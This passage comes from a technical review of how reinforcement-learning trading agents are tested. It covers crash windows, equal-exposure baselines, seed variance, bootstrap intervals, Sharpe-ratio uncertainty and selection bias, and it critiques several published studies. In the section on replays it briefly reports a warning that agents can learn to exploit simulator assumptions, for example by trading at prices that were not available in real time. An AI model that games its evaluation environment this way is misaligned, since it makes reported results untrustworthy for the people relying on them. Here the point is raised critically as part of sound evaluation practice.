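| End of February to 30 April | −1.4% | 28.5% |
| Whole year | +16.3% | 33.9% |

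All four windows contain the same crash, but an agent that held only cash would beat the index by 34 percentage points in the first window and trail it by 16 in the last. Starting a test exactly at the peak favours cautious agents, although nobody knew at the time that it was the peak. Ending it at the low means the agent never has to make the hard decision of when to buy back. A fairer window starts months before the peak and includes the recovery.

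The measure matters too. In the third window, total return shows a loss of 1.4%, but the index fell 28.5% along the way.

A crash test shows whether an agent learned from past crises if its training data contain similar ones, and whether it can cope with something new if they don't. Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, trained agents on 2009–2017 and tested them on 2020–2023. Their method sorts past shocks into groups, and March 2020 matched no group from the training years. On a set of broad-market and sector funds, an ordinary PPO agent had a median drawdown of 37.0% over the whole test, almost the same as the equal-weight portfolio's 37.1%. An agent that also trained on plausible shock scenarios had a median drawdown of 17.9%. Bendatu and Lu give only charts for the crash windows themselves.

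Srivastava and colleagues used a single stock, Netflix, to show resilience in the 2022 downturn. Netflix lost about a third of its value on one day that April, after it reported a fall in subscribers. An agent that did well on the stock may have handled one company's bad news, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a fall in the whole market.

### Three crises in PRUDEX-Compass

Sun and colleagues tested their eight methods on three windows of two months each: US stocks in March and April 2020, Chinese stocks in February and March 2021, and cryptocurrencies in April and May 2021, when several countries tightened regulation. They scored each result $m$ against the market average $m_{\text{avg}}$:

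$$m_{\text{score}}=\frac{m_{\text{avg}}}{|m_{\text{avg}}|}\left(\frac{m}{m_{\text{avg}}}-1\right)k+1=\frac{m-m_{\text{avg}}}{|m_{\text{avg}}|}\,k+1$$

Here $k$ is a scale factor. The first fraction corrects the sign, which the compass's profit score does not do. If the market average loses 10%, an agent that loses 8% scores $1+0.2k$ and one that loses 12% scores $1-0.2k$.

Market averages close to zero still distort the score, as they do in the compass. An agent that does two percentage points worse than a market down 20% scores $1-0.1k$. The same shortfall scores $1-1.4k$ in a market down 1.4%, as the S&P 500 was over the same two months of 2020. Bars from different markets are therefore hard to compare.

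Sun and colleagues rate AlphaMix+ the best method overall, but it did poorly in these windows, while DeepTrader and SARL did better. They conclude that "radical" methods suit extreme markets. The label doesn't fit DeepTrader well, since its reward penalises drawdown, and the paper they cite in support is about value-at-risk in the oil market. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that AlphaMix+ weighted US stocks and cryptocurrencies nearly equally, which left it little room to beat the market average there. Over the whole of 2020, AlphaMix+ returned more on US stocks (12.7%) than DeepTrader (10.2%) or SARL (9.2%).

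The experiment has other weaknesses:

- Sun and colleagues plotted only total return and the Sharpe ratio. Neither shows how far an agent fell before the April rebound, and negative Sharpe ratios rank agents badly even with the sign correction.
- The US window opens after the February peak. By the end of February the S&P 500 had already lost 12.8%, so the test ignores how the agents handled the first part of the crash.
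- The stated Chinese window can't come from the stated data, which end on 1 September 2020. China's strict lockdowns were in early 2020, so "2021" is probably a misprint.

### An options market maker tested on every 40-day window

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid picking a crisis by hand. The options in the paper give their owner the right to buy or sell the S&P 500 index at a fixed price. A market maker trades options with clients and builds up a collection of them, called a book, whose value moves with the index. The book's delta is how much its value changes when the index rises by one point. The standard protection, delta hedging, is to hold an offsetting position in the index so that gains and losses from small moves cancel out.

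Each day, the RL agent chooses a hedge ratio, the share of the book's delta to offset. The ratio can range from −0.2 to 2, where 1 is ordinary delta hedging. The agent observes only the book's delta and the index level relative to the start of the episode. The algorithm is a version of TD3 that estimates the whole distribution of future profit and loss. It trains the agent to improve CVaR, the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases.

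Chen and colleagues trained the agent on data from 1996 to 2017, which include the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. They tested it on January 2018 to August 2023, in episodes of 40 trading days starting on 1,386 different dates. They then sorted the episodes into four quadrants by whether the index rose or fell and whether its annualised volatility was above 26.3%, a threshold that only a tenth of episodes exceeded. These are the average losses in the worst 5% of episodes, pooled over five training runs:

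| Market during the episode | Delta hedging | RL agent | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile, falling | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Calm, falling | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Calm, rising | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
| Volatile, rising | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
| All episodes | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The agent usually left the market maker with a small bet on a falling index. This bet makes money in crashes and loses money in rallies, on average 0.65 per episode. A test on March 2020 alone would have shown the gains but missed these losses.

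The algorithm's performance depended heavily on its training data. Averaged over three runs, it did 1.0% worse than delta hedging when trained on simulated paths with constant volatility, and therefore without real crashes. It did 1.1% better when trained in a simulator with changing volatility, and 3.3% better when trained on real history. The agent trained on real history seems to have learned something from the earlier crises that carried over to the later ones.

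Chen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the 2.5-point overall improvement with a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the test results and recalculates the improvement each time. When they drew start dates independently, the 95% interval was 1.1 to 3.8 points. But neighbouring episodes overlap heavily. Drawing blocks of 63 consecutive trading days keeps these episodes together and widens the interval to −2.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero.

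The evidence for the volatile quadrants is even weaker. The 1,386 start dates amount to about 35 non-overlapping episodes, and a tenth of those is three or four. The 8.9% figure may depend mostly on the COVID crash.

### The tariff shock of 2025 and later sell-offs

In *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios*, Choudhary, Orra and Thakur (2025) trained a PPO agent on simulated crashes to prepare it for real ones. They generated price falls of adjustable severity with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The agent also trained on real prices of the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2011 to 2023. The test period ran from January 2024 to July 2025 and included the market fall in April 2025 after the US announced new tariffs.

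| | Annual return | Volatility | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with generated crashes | 34.7% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| PPO without them | 29.2% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Mean-variance portfolio | 15.1% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Dow Jones index | 11.1% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

The table covers all 19 months, but the index's drawdown matches its fall from December 2024 to 8 April 2025, so the drawdown column measures the tariff shock at least for the index. The agent's drawdown was only slightly shallower than the index's and was deeper than the mean-variance portfolio's. The agent had a much higher return, and a shallower drawdown than the version without generated crashes, but Choudhary and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the difference could be luck.

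They also call the tariff crisis "unseen", yet they write that the generated crashes used patterns from 2007–2009, 2020–2021 and 2025. The stated training data do not include 2007–2009 or 2025. This may just be careless wording, but if it is accurate, the agent trained on generated crashes based partly on the crisis used to test it.

Few RL tests cover later sell-offs. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) uses a test period from January 2024 to 5 June 2026. Its agent decides when to close positions that lose money if the S&P 500 moves far in either direction, so the tariff shock is a relevant test. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly cryptocurrency prices up to February 2026. The three coins in the study fell 15%, 25% and 32% in one hour on 10 October 2025, but the paper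 does not report the agents' results for that hour separately.

No RL results for the sell-off in AI-related shares in autumn 2026 seem to be public yet.

### Skill or low exposure

An agent that always keeps three quarters of the account in cash will lose about a quarter as much as the market in any crash, even if it predicts nothing. In the cryptocurrency study, two agents that Aldridge and colleagues designed to be cautious stopped holding any coins. The group rightly calls this a degenerate solution, but those agents would lose nothing in any crash test.

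A low drawdown is ambiguous unless the researcher also reports the agent's positions. *Quantum-Enhanced Forecasting for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2025) describes a currency agent with a drawdown of 0.92%, and suggests that it either held cash during bad moves or cut its losses early. Readers could tell which from a log of its positions.

The check is to compare the agent with a baseline of equal exposure. Let $e_t$ be the share of the account in stocks on day $t$ and $r_t$ the stocks' return that day. If cash earns nothing, the agent's average daily return before costs is

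$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t r_t=\bar e\,\bar r+\text{Cov}(e_t,r_t)$$

The first term is the return of a baseline that always holds the agent's average exposure $\bar e$. The second is the contribution of timing, which is positive if the agent had more exposure to stocks on days when they did better.

When an agent is compared with a portfolio that constantly holds the agent's average exposure, that average has to include calm periods. Suppose stocks fall 30% in a two-month crash. Agent A holds 40% in stocks all year, while Agent B holds 90% in calm months and 40% during the crash. Both lose about 12% in the crash. If the average covered only the crash, both agents would have the same 40% baseline, and the test would miss the difference between them. Over the whole year, A's average is still 40%, so its baseline loses the same 12% and A avoided no loss through timing. B's average is 82%, and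 a portfolio with a constant 82% in stocks would have lost about 25%, so B avoided about half of that loss by selling in time.

Real results make the same point. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained agents to divide an account between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and tested them on 2020–2022. The two constant portfolios in this table are estimates from the buy-and-hold figures, without trading costs:

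| | Total return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 17.6% | 34.1% | 0.34 |
| PPO with a drawdown penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 0.33 |
| Constant 25% in SPY | about 6% | about 9% | 0.34 |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.6% | 18.5% | 0.64 |
| Constant 50% in SPY | about 11% | about 18% | 0.34 |

PPO with a drawdown penalty cut the drawdown by almost three quarters, which looks like excellent risk control. A constant 25% in SPY would have done the same. (The result isn't stable either. Duong and Huynh report an average drawdown of 35.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A run with 9.5% can't be one of those five, although its seed is on the list.)

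PPO-HRAP passes the check. It held an average of 88% in SPY when expected volatility was low and 43% when it was high. It returned more than any constant share between those two, which would have returned about 10% to 17%. But a handwritten rule based on recent trends and volatility determines 60% of each position, and the comparison doesn't include the rule on its own. The timing helped in this period, but it is unclear how much of it the agent learned.

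When an agent holds many stocks, beta is a better measure of exposure than the share of money invested, because some stocks move much less than the market. The strategy in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* had a maximum drawdown of 2.8%, compared with 23.8% for SPY, but its beta was only 0.058. Putting 5.8% of the account in SPY and leaving the rest in cash would have produced a smaller drawdown, about 1.4%, and a higher return, about 0.8% a year compared with the strategy's 0.55%.

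The Sharpe ratio is a quick first check because it stays the same at any constant exposure. If an agent's drawdown is much lower than the market's but its Sharpe ratio is the same, low exposure is the likely reason, though not the only possible one. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) compares a benchmark portfolio with a policy that adjusts risk to protect a minimum value. Both had a drawdown of 38%, and the policy's Sharpe ratio was no better, but the policy earned 10.5% a year while the benchmark earned 8.9%.

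Chen and colleagues also checked the effect of exposure by comparing the RL agent with a rule that makes a fixed bet against the index, equal to the agent's average bet. The agent was still 1.2 points better, so about half of its 2.5-point improvement came from varying the bet. The interval for this difference, 0.6 to 1.9 points, was calculated as if start dates were independent, so it is probably too narrow.

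Portfolios with equal market exposure can carry different risks, as the losses of market-neutral funds in October 2026 showed. These funds balance their positions so that market-wide movements roughly cancel out. An index of them lost 2.48% that month, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026) reports that computer-driven market-neutral strategies in China lost 3% to 5%. These funds and strategies are not RL agents, but an agent with the same positions would have had the same losses, while a baseline with the same near-zero beta would have lost almost nothing.

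### What one crisis can establish

A bad result on a past crash is more informative than a good one. An agent that loses far more than an equal-exposure baseline in March 2020 has a weakness that real market conditions can expose, while an agent that loses less may have been lucky. If methods without skill have an even chance of beating the market average in a crisis, on average one in eight would beat it in all three PRUDEX-Compass windows.

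Testing an agent on more stocks or countries in the same crash adds little evidence, because nearly everything fell together in March 2020. Testing it on different kinds of crisis adds more. An agent that sells after prices fall and buys back when they recover can do well in a slow decline like that of 2022, but in 2020 it could have sold near the low and missed the rebound.

Some agents have good long-run results but offer no protection in a crash. In *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025), PPO returned 14.6% a year over 2020–2025, compared with 12.9% for buy-and-hold, but both had drawdowns of about 38%. The agents gained by choosing among stocks rather than by leaving the market.

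### What a replay leaves out

In a replay of a past crash, an agent can sell at the recorded price no matter how fast the market is falling. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that agents can learn to exploit such assumptions, for example by trading at a price that was not available in real time.

Trading costs rise in a real crash because market makers withdraw orders. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widens, and large sales push the price down further. PPO-HRAP traded about 51 times the value of its account over the three-year test. At the flat 0.1% cost that Duong and Huynh assumed, trading cost about 5% of the account. At 0.3% it would have cost about 15%, and the agent would have earned less than buy-and-hold. Chen and colleagues recalculated their results for costs of up to 0.2%, and their agent kept its advantage, but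 they applied the same rate on calm and chaotic days.

US exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020 after the S&P 500 fell 7%, but daily closing prices don't show these halts. Cryptocurrency exchanges mostly lack such halts, as Aldridge and colleagues note, so an agent there can keep selling as the market collapses. Lenders can also force investors who trade with borrowed money to sell after prices have fallen.

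In tests that replay past crashes, the market also doesn't react to the agents' trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) replays the daily returns of seven past crises and adds the price effects of simulated AI wealth managers, which sell as volatility rises. With a 10% share of the market, they deepened the 2020 drawdown by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back before the low, so the final low was no deeper. Trading halts may not prevent agents from deepening a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a crash in which trading paused twice per run, but 400 language-model agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

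A researcher can make an ordinary replay of a crash more realistic by charging wider spreads on volatile days, delaying each order and blocking trades during recorded halts. These changes hurt an agent that sells during the crash much more than one that held few stocks beforehand, so they can reverse the agents' ranking.

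## Repeated training runs and statistical uncertainty

The crash tests above score policies that have already been trained. Training the same algorithm again on the same prices usually produces a different policy, which may do better or worse in the same crash. Even if the new policy also scores well, it might not do so in a different market.

### Why two runs differ

Random numbers affect the initial weights, the exploration and often which past experience the agent learns from next. Small differences can then grow. For example, PPO learns from the trades its current policy makes, so one different trade early on changes the data for the next update, which changes the following trades.

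Fixing the random seed does not always make a run repeatable. Lin and colleagues checked that two runs with the same seed start with bit-for-bit identical network weights. But a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Their agent holds the 15 stocks with the highest weights, so a tiny rounding difference could swap the 15th stock for the 16th. They suggest, but did not test, that such differences explain why their five runs of one seed ended up 390 percentage points apart.

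The problem also occurs outside trading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a game-playing algorithm 100 times, then repeated all 100 runs with the same random seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

Software can force arithmetic to run in a fixed order, though this makes it somewhat slower. A fixed order helps researchers reproduce a particular run, but it does not show what would have happened with another seed.

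Even nearly identical policies can earn very different returns. Lin and colleagues also trained pairs of networks, each pair starting from the same weights, to imitate a simple momentum rule. The two networks in a pair shared an average of 13.67 of their 15 stocks each day, yet their returns over the test differed by up to 311 percentage points.

### Seed, settings and market path

A test result depends on the seed, on the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the researcher chooses before training) and on the prices that happened to occur in the test period. Suppose a paper reports an average over $n$ seeds, with one choice of settings and one test period. If the three sources of error are independent, the variance of that average is roughly

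$$\sigma^2_{\text{path}}+\sigma^2_{\text{settings}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n}$$

Running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the random seed. In the US stock test of 2020, Sun and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 for AlphaMix+, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across five seeds. Seed variation therefore gives the five-seed average a standard error of 0.04/√5, or about 0.02. The standard error from having only one year of prices is about 1, or fifty times as large.

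### What a mean over five seeds is worth

The result tables of Sun and colleagues give a mean and a standard deviation over five seeds. With so few runs, the usual 95% interval for the mean reaches 1.24 standard deviations to each side:

| Test | Method | Return, mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies, 2021 | SAC | 377% ± 982 | −842% to 1,596% |
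| | AlphaMix+ | 291% ± 71 | 203% to 379% |
| US stocks, 2020 | SAC | 7.8% ± 21.1 | −18% to 34% |
| | AlphaMix+ | 12.7% ± 1.7 | 10.6% to 14.8% |

The first interval includes impossible losses, because an account that doesn't borrow can't lose more than 100%. The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which SAC's five returns can't have had. A mean of 377% and a standard deviation of 982 are only possible together if one run made about 2,130% and the other four lost about 61% on average. The mean would then be far from the return of every run, and an investor who deployed one of them at random would probably have lost money. But four heavy losses are hard to reconcile with SAC's Sharpe ratios in the same test, which averaged 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the 982 may be a misprint.

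On US stocks, AlphaMix+ beat SAC by 4.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is 9.5 points, so five more seeds could easily reverse the order. The difference in spread is much clearer. Excluding IMIT and its repeated rows, AlphaMix+ had the smallest standard deviation of returns in eight of the 12 tests.

However, consistency across seeds is not evidence of skill, because an agent that ignores prices and always holds equal weights has a standard deviation of zero. AlphaMix+ was close to equal weighting in three of its four markets, which probably explains part of its consistency. Among the frozen agents of Go and colleagues, SAC returned 13.77% a year on stocks with a standard deviation of 0.05 points between seeds, and its portfolio was probably also close to equal weighting. TD3 returned 12.93% with a standard deviation of 4.81 points.

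The standard deviation is a rough estimate. With five runs from a bell-shaped distribution, the true value could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the reported one. A few runs may also miss rare extreme results. Two of the 100 agents that Lin and colleagues trained returned 1,128% and 2,222%, while the median was 190%. Five runs picked at random from those 100 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including one of the two, and their mean would then be around 380% or 600%, depending on which.

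### Performance profiles and interquartile means

Agarwal and colleagues studied how far results from a few runs can be trusted when each run takes a lot of computing. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score across games was so unstable that estimating it accurately took about 50 to 100 runs, while most papers used three to ten. The researchers also proposed several tools for drawing more reliable conclusions from a few runs, and PRUDEX-Compass adopted some of them for trading.

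Ten invented scores are enough to show how they work. Suppose an agent runs with five seeds in each of two markets, and 50 stands for the result of the equal-weight portfolio:

| Market | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 42, 47, 51, 56, 59 | 51 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 5, 20, 38, 70, 312 | 89 |

A performance profile gives the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$. For $M$ markets with $N$ runs each, and $x_{m,n}$ as the score of run $n$ in market $m$, it is

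$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the ten scores:

| Threshold | 0 | 25 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs above it | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The profile shows that only half the runs beat the market and that a single run produced the long tail on the right. The overall mean of 70, taken alone, would suggest an agent well ahead of the market.

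The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. A quarter of ten runs is two and a half, so the third-lowest and third-highest scores get half weight. The IQM here is 48.9 and the median is 49, but the median is less sensitive to bad results. If the lowest four scores all fell to zero, the median would still be 49, while the IQM would drop to 36.7.

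Sun and colleagues conclude from their profile that AlphaMix+ had the fewest bad runs and that SAC was the most likely to reach a score of 100. Their main text describes a score of 100 as more than twice the market average, but under the formula in their appendix, a result 20% better is enough.

### Stratified bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which draws from each market separately to keep the mix of markets fixed. Each new sample contains five draws from the stock scores and five from the cryptocurrency scores, with repeats allowed. The researcher calculates the statistic for each of several thousand samples, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

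The interval for the mean of the ten scores runs from about 34 to 127. It is so wide because the score of 312 is missing from a third of the samples and appears at least twice in a quarter of them. The interval can also be too narrow when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues compared their intervals with results from 200 runs and found that ten runs per game gave good coverage but three did not.

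They also recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. This probability was only 50% to 70% for several published claims of progress on a standard set of games. Lin and colleagues calculated it for their agents against random stock picks with the same amount of trading. It was 52% before costs, with a bootstrap interval of 44% to 60%, which is compatible with no advantage or a modest one.

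These intervals show only how much results would vary if the training were repeated and tested on the same tasks. For Atari, that is most of what matters, because the games stay the same. Markets change, so intervals computed on 2021 data don't measure how well a policy would perform in later years, which is what a trader needs to know.

### Rank distributions, and a plot that contradicts its tables

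A rank distribution gives the share of cases in which a method comes first, second and so on. Extreme scores can't dominate it, since a win by 1% and a win by 1,000% both count as first place. Sun and colleagues ranked eight methods in 60 cases (four markets, three periods and five seeds). They write that AlphaMix+ slightly outperformed the others, ranking in the top two 27% of the time for total return and 35% of the time for the Sharpe ratio. Random ranking would put each of the eight methods in the top two 25% of the time, which is only slightly less than the AlphaMix+ figure for total return.

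Sun and colleagues used the same kind of plot to rank SAC first on volatility, although the averages in all 12 result tables contradict that ranking. Differences among individual runs don't explain the contradiction. On US stocks in 2021, daily volatility over five runs averaged 0.91% for SAC and 0.74% for AlphaMix+, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. None of five values can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so every SAC run was more volatile than every AlphaMix+ run. The same is true in at least four other tests.

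The plotting program probably ranked the highest volatility first, although lower is better according to the plot's footnote. A plot of ranks has no units, so a reversed order looks as plausible as the right one. Checking the ranks against two or three averages in the tables takes a minute and catches this kind of mistake.

### Dispersion and tail risk across runs

The IQM has an awkward property for trading, which is that it throws away the worst quarter of the runs. Somebody who plans to put money into one trained agent will want to know about those. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure dispersion and tail risk separately. For dispersion they use the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and for tail risk they use CVaR:

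| Where performance varies | Dispersion | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| During one training run | IQR of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown from the best performance so far |
| Across training runs | IQR across runs | average of the worst runs |
| Across trials of one finished policy | IQR across trials | average of the worst trials |

CVaR and drawdown come from finance, but here they are applied to training curves instead of account values. In the invented example, the stock runs have an IQR of 9 and the worst fifth score 42, while the cryptocurrency runs have an IQR of 50 and the worst fifth score 5.

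Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated physical-control tasks, 30 times per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their trained policies were relatively unreliable, which a ranking by median alone would have missed. Researchers still use these reliability measures. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses them to test how the choice of reward affects the reliability of training.

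The last row of the table can be misleading in trading, because a finished policy that always takes the same action in the same state gives exactly the same result each time it is replayed on the same prices. Dispersion and the gap between average and worst trials are then zero, however fragile the policy is. To get meaningful values, the researcher has to vary the start date or use artificial prices.

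### How much of a tuning gain is noise

Researchers often compare settings on a handful of seeds and keep the best. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the resulting gain is real. They varied eight hyperparameters one at a time, with five seeds per variant, and scored each variant on three validation years. The best variant, with triple the learning rate, beat the original settings by 13.4 percentage points. They then ran the unchanged original settings five more times and scored 8.2 points higher than before.

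The higher learning rate did improve validation results, though by less than the five-seed comparison had suggested. With 100 seeds for each version, the median validation result was 13.3 points above the benchmark for the new settings and 6.0 points above it for the old ones, a difference that is very unlikely to come from the seeds. Most of this improvement did not carry over to the test period, where 35 of the 100 new agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 of the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

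Results also depend on which saved version of each agent is tested. The versions that Lin and colleagues picked by validation score trailed buy-and-hold by a median of 50 points, and 29 beat it. The final versions from the same training runs trailed by a median of 96 points, and 18 beat it. Papers that use the same algorithm but select versions differently are therefore hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues found that some of the published advantage of SUNRISE, the method from which AlphaMix+ takes its weighting, came from an unusual selection rule.

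Lin and colleagues also tried to replicate one of their findings. In eight pairs of imitation-trained networks, pairs with fewer stocks in common tended to have larger differences in return, with a rank correlation of −0.905. They wrote down their predictions, then trained six new pairs. The correlation had the same sign but was weaker, at −0.771, and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Six pairs are too few to confirm or rule out the relationship.

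### The standard error of the Sharpe ratio

Even if an agent's results don't vary between seeds, its Sharpe ratio is uncertain because the test period is only a sample of possible markets. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the size of this uncertainty under several sets of assumptions. In the simplest case, the $T$ returns are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the risk-free rate is zero, so the true Sharpe ratio per period is $S=\mu/\sigma$.

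The estimated mean has a variance of $\sigma^2/T$, and the estimated standard deviation has a variance of about $\sigma^2/2T$. The two errors are independent. A small error in the mean changes the ratio by $1/\sigma$ times that error, and a small error in the standard deviation changes it by $-\mu/\sigma^2$ times that error. Squaring these factors and adding up gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat S)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2T}=\frac{1+S^2/2}{T}$$

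An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to a daily ratio $S$ of 1/√252, or about 0.063. With one year of daily returns, the standard error of the daily ratio is $\sqrt{(1 + S^2/2)/252}$. Since $S^2/2$ is only 0.002, this is almost exactly 1/√252, which becomes 1 when multiplied by √252 to annualise it. A 95% interval around an observed annual ratio of 1 therefore runs from about −1 to 3.

Over $Y$ years the standard error is about $1/\sqrt Y$. It depends on the length of the test and hardly at all on how often the agent trades, so switching from daily to hourly returns doesn't help. To tell a positive ratio from zero, a researcher needs the following number of years:

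| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of a significant result | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |

Here "significant" means an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. After four years, an agent whose true ratio is 1 still fails that test half the time.

*Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the Sharpe ratio of a stock-market factor over the ten years from 2011 to 2020. The interval's half-width is 0.63, close to the 0.62 given by the rule (1.96/√10). The same source includes a correction for returns that aren't normally distributed. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and daily returns with a moderate tendency towards large losses (a skewness of −1), the correction raises the standard error by only about 3%. Dependence between returns can have a larger effect.

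Seed tests can make a result look much more precise than it is. *F²Agent* (2026), a paper on a multimodal trading system, reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.2096 ± 0.0102 from three seeds in an experiment on Apple shares and Bitcoin, and presents the small spread as a sign of a more reliable risk-return profile. The spread leaves out the uncertainty that comes from testing on a single market path. Even with four years of test data, the standard error from that source would be about 0.5, roughly fifty times the quoted spread. The paper's significance test compares returns seed by seed, so it also leaves out this uncertainty.

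*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes, the first of which is reporting a Sharpe ratio without its statistical significance. Agarwal and colleagues agree that a single number is not enough but advise against significance tests, because people misread them as a yes-or-no answer. An interval estimate seems better for trading agents, because a result that is not significant after one year could come from a useless agent or an excellent one, and the width of the interval makes that obvious.

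### Why 60 runs are not 60 tests

PRUDEX-Compass ran each method 60 times, but on only 12 combinations of market and year. Five seeds in the same year face the same rally or crash, so their results tend to be similar. If $m$ runs share each period and the results within a period have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

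independent ones. On US stocks, AlphaMix+ returned 20.7%, 12.7% and 25.1% in its three test years, while the standard deviation between its seeds was less than two points in each year. That implies a correlation of about 0.94, so its 15 runs are worth roughly three. The years themselves aren't fully independent either. The US, Chinese and cryptocurrency tests labelled 2020 all contain the COVID crash.

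Lin and colleagues show how treating seeds as independent can mislead. They measured the rank correlation between each agent's stock weights and the next returns. The average over 100 seeds was 0.0043, and 66 seeds had a positive value. A test that treats the seeds as independent gives p = 0.00018, which looks like very strong evidence of predictive skill. But all 100 agents traded on the same 345 days. Lin and colleagues rejected the p-value because chance variation over that many days gives a standard error of about 0.0054, which is larger than the average correlation.

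### Block and paired bootstraps

To include the market path, a bootstrap has to draw days as well as seeds. To compare two agents, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Line up the two agents' daily returns by date.
2. Draw blocks of, say, 20 consecutive days at random, with repeats allowed, until they add up to the length of the original test. Use the same dates for both agents.
3. Draw a random set of seeds for each agent, and calculate the difference between the average Sharpe ratios.
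4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling the data in blocks keeps volatile days together, as they are in real markets. This can change the conclusion, as it did in the options study by Chen and colleagues.

Using the same dates for both agents, which makes the bootstrap paired, removes the market movements that they share. If their daily returns have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios is about

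$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{Y}}$$

With one year of data, the standard error of the difference between two agents' annualized Sharpe ratios is 1.4 if their returns are uncorrelated. It falls to 0.24 if the correlation is 0.97, which is plausible for two diversified portfolios of the same stocks. Comparing two similar agents therefore takes much less data than showing that either one is profitable.

Even when two methods' returns are highly correlated, it can take more than a year of test data to tell which method is better. On US stocks in 2021, AlphaMix+ had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.64 and EIIE had 1.39. The lead of 0.25 is four times the standard error from random seeds, so AlphaMix+ would very likely lead again if Sun and colleagues retrained both methods and retested them on 2021. But with a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods' returns, the lead is only about as large as the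 standard error from testing on a single year of prices.

Go and colleagues paired each adapted agent with a frozen one that started from the same parameters, so luck in the original training affected both. TD3's average return rose from 12.9% to 36.3% with adaptation, and the seed-related standard error of the higher figure is about 2.4 points. Variation between seeds can't explain that gain, but the experiment covers just three years.

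These bootstraps only partly solve the problem, because they rearrange returns the agents already earned. A one-year test contains about a dozen separate 20-day blocks, and if none of them includes a crash, no resample will either. The agents also don't react to the new order of events and aren't retrained on different historical data.

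## Selection among many trials and overfitting to past data

Extra seeds and bootstraps measure the luck in a chosen agent's results, but not the luck added by choosing that agent from many. If a researcher tests 50 independent strategies with no skill on one year of prices, the best will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 on average. Its expected Sharpe ratio on new data is still zero.

This follows from the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, which is about 1 for a one-year test. The 50 results behave like random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of 50 such draws averages 2.25. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for $N$ worthless strategies and a test of $y$ years:

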